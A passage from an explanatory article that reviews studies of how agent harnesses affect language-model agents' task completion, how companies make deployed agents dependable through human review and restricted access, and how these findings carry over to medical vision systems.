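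Yao and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Models with higher average scores varied less across the seven harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But the share of tasks completed in full depended on the harness. It ranged from 23.0% to 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average score, and from 22.3% to 35.8% for GLM-5.3. The researchers ran each task only once for each pair of model and harness, and chance could produce a gap of several points between the best and worst of seven harnesses, so the wider range for GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that the harness matters.

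Choosing a separate harness for each model, rather than one for all, raised full completion on new tasks by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the average score. Matching harnesses to models may therefore help a little when unfinished work is useless, as for a company that sends output straight to customers, but may not help someone who edits every draft. OpenCode is the best-supported choice for a team that has to use one harness with several models, because it stayed first in Zhang and colleagues' combined ranking when they left out any one model or benchmark.

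Results still vary between runs, even with better models and harnesses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax in OpenCode solved 82.2% of the 45 difficult issues at least once in four attempts, but its average success rate was 62.8%. The gap between these two measures was 18 and 21 points for the two reference systems, which paired stronger models with their own developers' harnesses. This is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved slowly in newer models.

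### How companies make agents dependable

Companies that deploy agents rely heavily on the agents' surroundings. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so many figures cover fewer agents. Among 60 agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review.

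In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated software incidents could read the live system but not change it, so it wrote reports for engineers. Other teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy first, or gave the agent only its user's access rights. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get reliability mainly from the design of the whole system rather than from changes to the model.

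One of their findings shows how a model and its surroundings interact in practice. Teams fit their prompts, harnesses and tests to a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model can break an agent that worked before. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

However, the survey of agents in use can't show that these precautions made them succeed, because it has no comparable data on failed projects. Suppose 68% of surviving agents have short step limits. If 68% of abandoned agents had them too, the limits made no difference to survival. If only 20% did, the limits may have helped, or companies may have kept the agents whose jobs were already short.

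The study doesn't show that the model is unimportant. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used proprietary models, mostly choosing the strongest available. Simple workflows may be enough only because the models in them are already good. The answers came largely from people in the researchers' professional networks. They date from April to November 2025, before the current models, so teams may allow agents more steps now.

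### What carries over to vision systems

The percentages in these studies don't apply to an image classifier, which doesn't call tools, manage a conversation history or decide when to stop. Its surroundings are the camera, the software that prepares the image, the alarm threshold and the person who receives the case, none of which these experiments varied.

Some studies did involve images, but they tested agents that used tools. Yao and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 averaged 28.1 in Codex CLI and 72.7 in OpenClaw on 26 tasks with images or other non-text material. The gap is large but comes from a single run of each task. Wang and colleagues included tasks that required finding tumours on microscope slides, but they gave these to language-model agents, not to a trained tumour detector. These results are much more relevant to an agent that examines images as part of a longer job than to a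 model that only labels X-rays.

The model and its surroundings also interact in vision systems. In D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease experiment, the effect of changing the camera depended on the version of the model, just as OpenCode's effect depended on whether it ran DeepSeek or MiniMax.

A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own system. If it keeps the original images, it can run them through the old and new preparation software and the old and new classifiers, then compare all four combinations. If the new classifier does better only with the new software, the hospital should replace both together. Testing the reviewers is harder, because a doctor who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh with a different model's advice. The hospital would have to assign similar cases at random to doctors working with each model.
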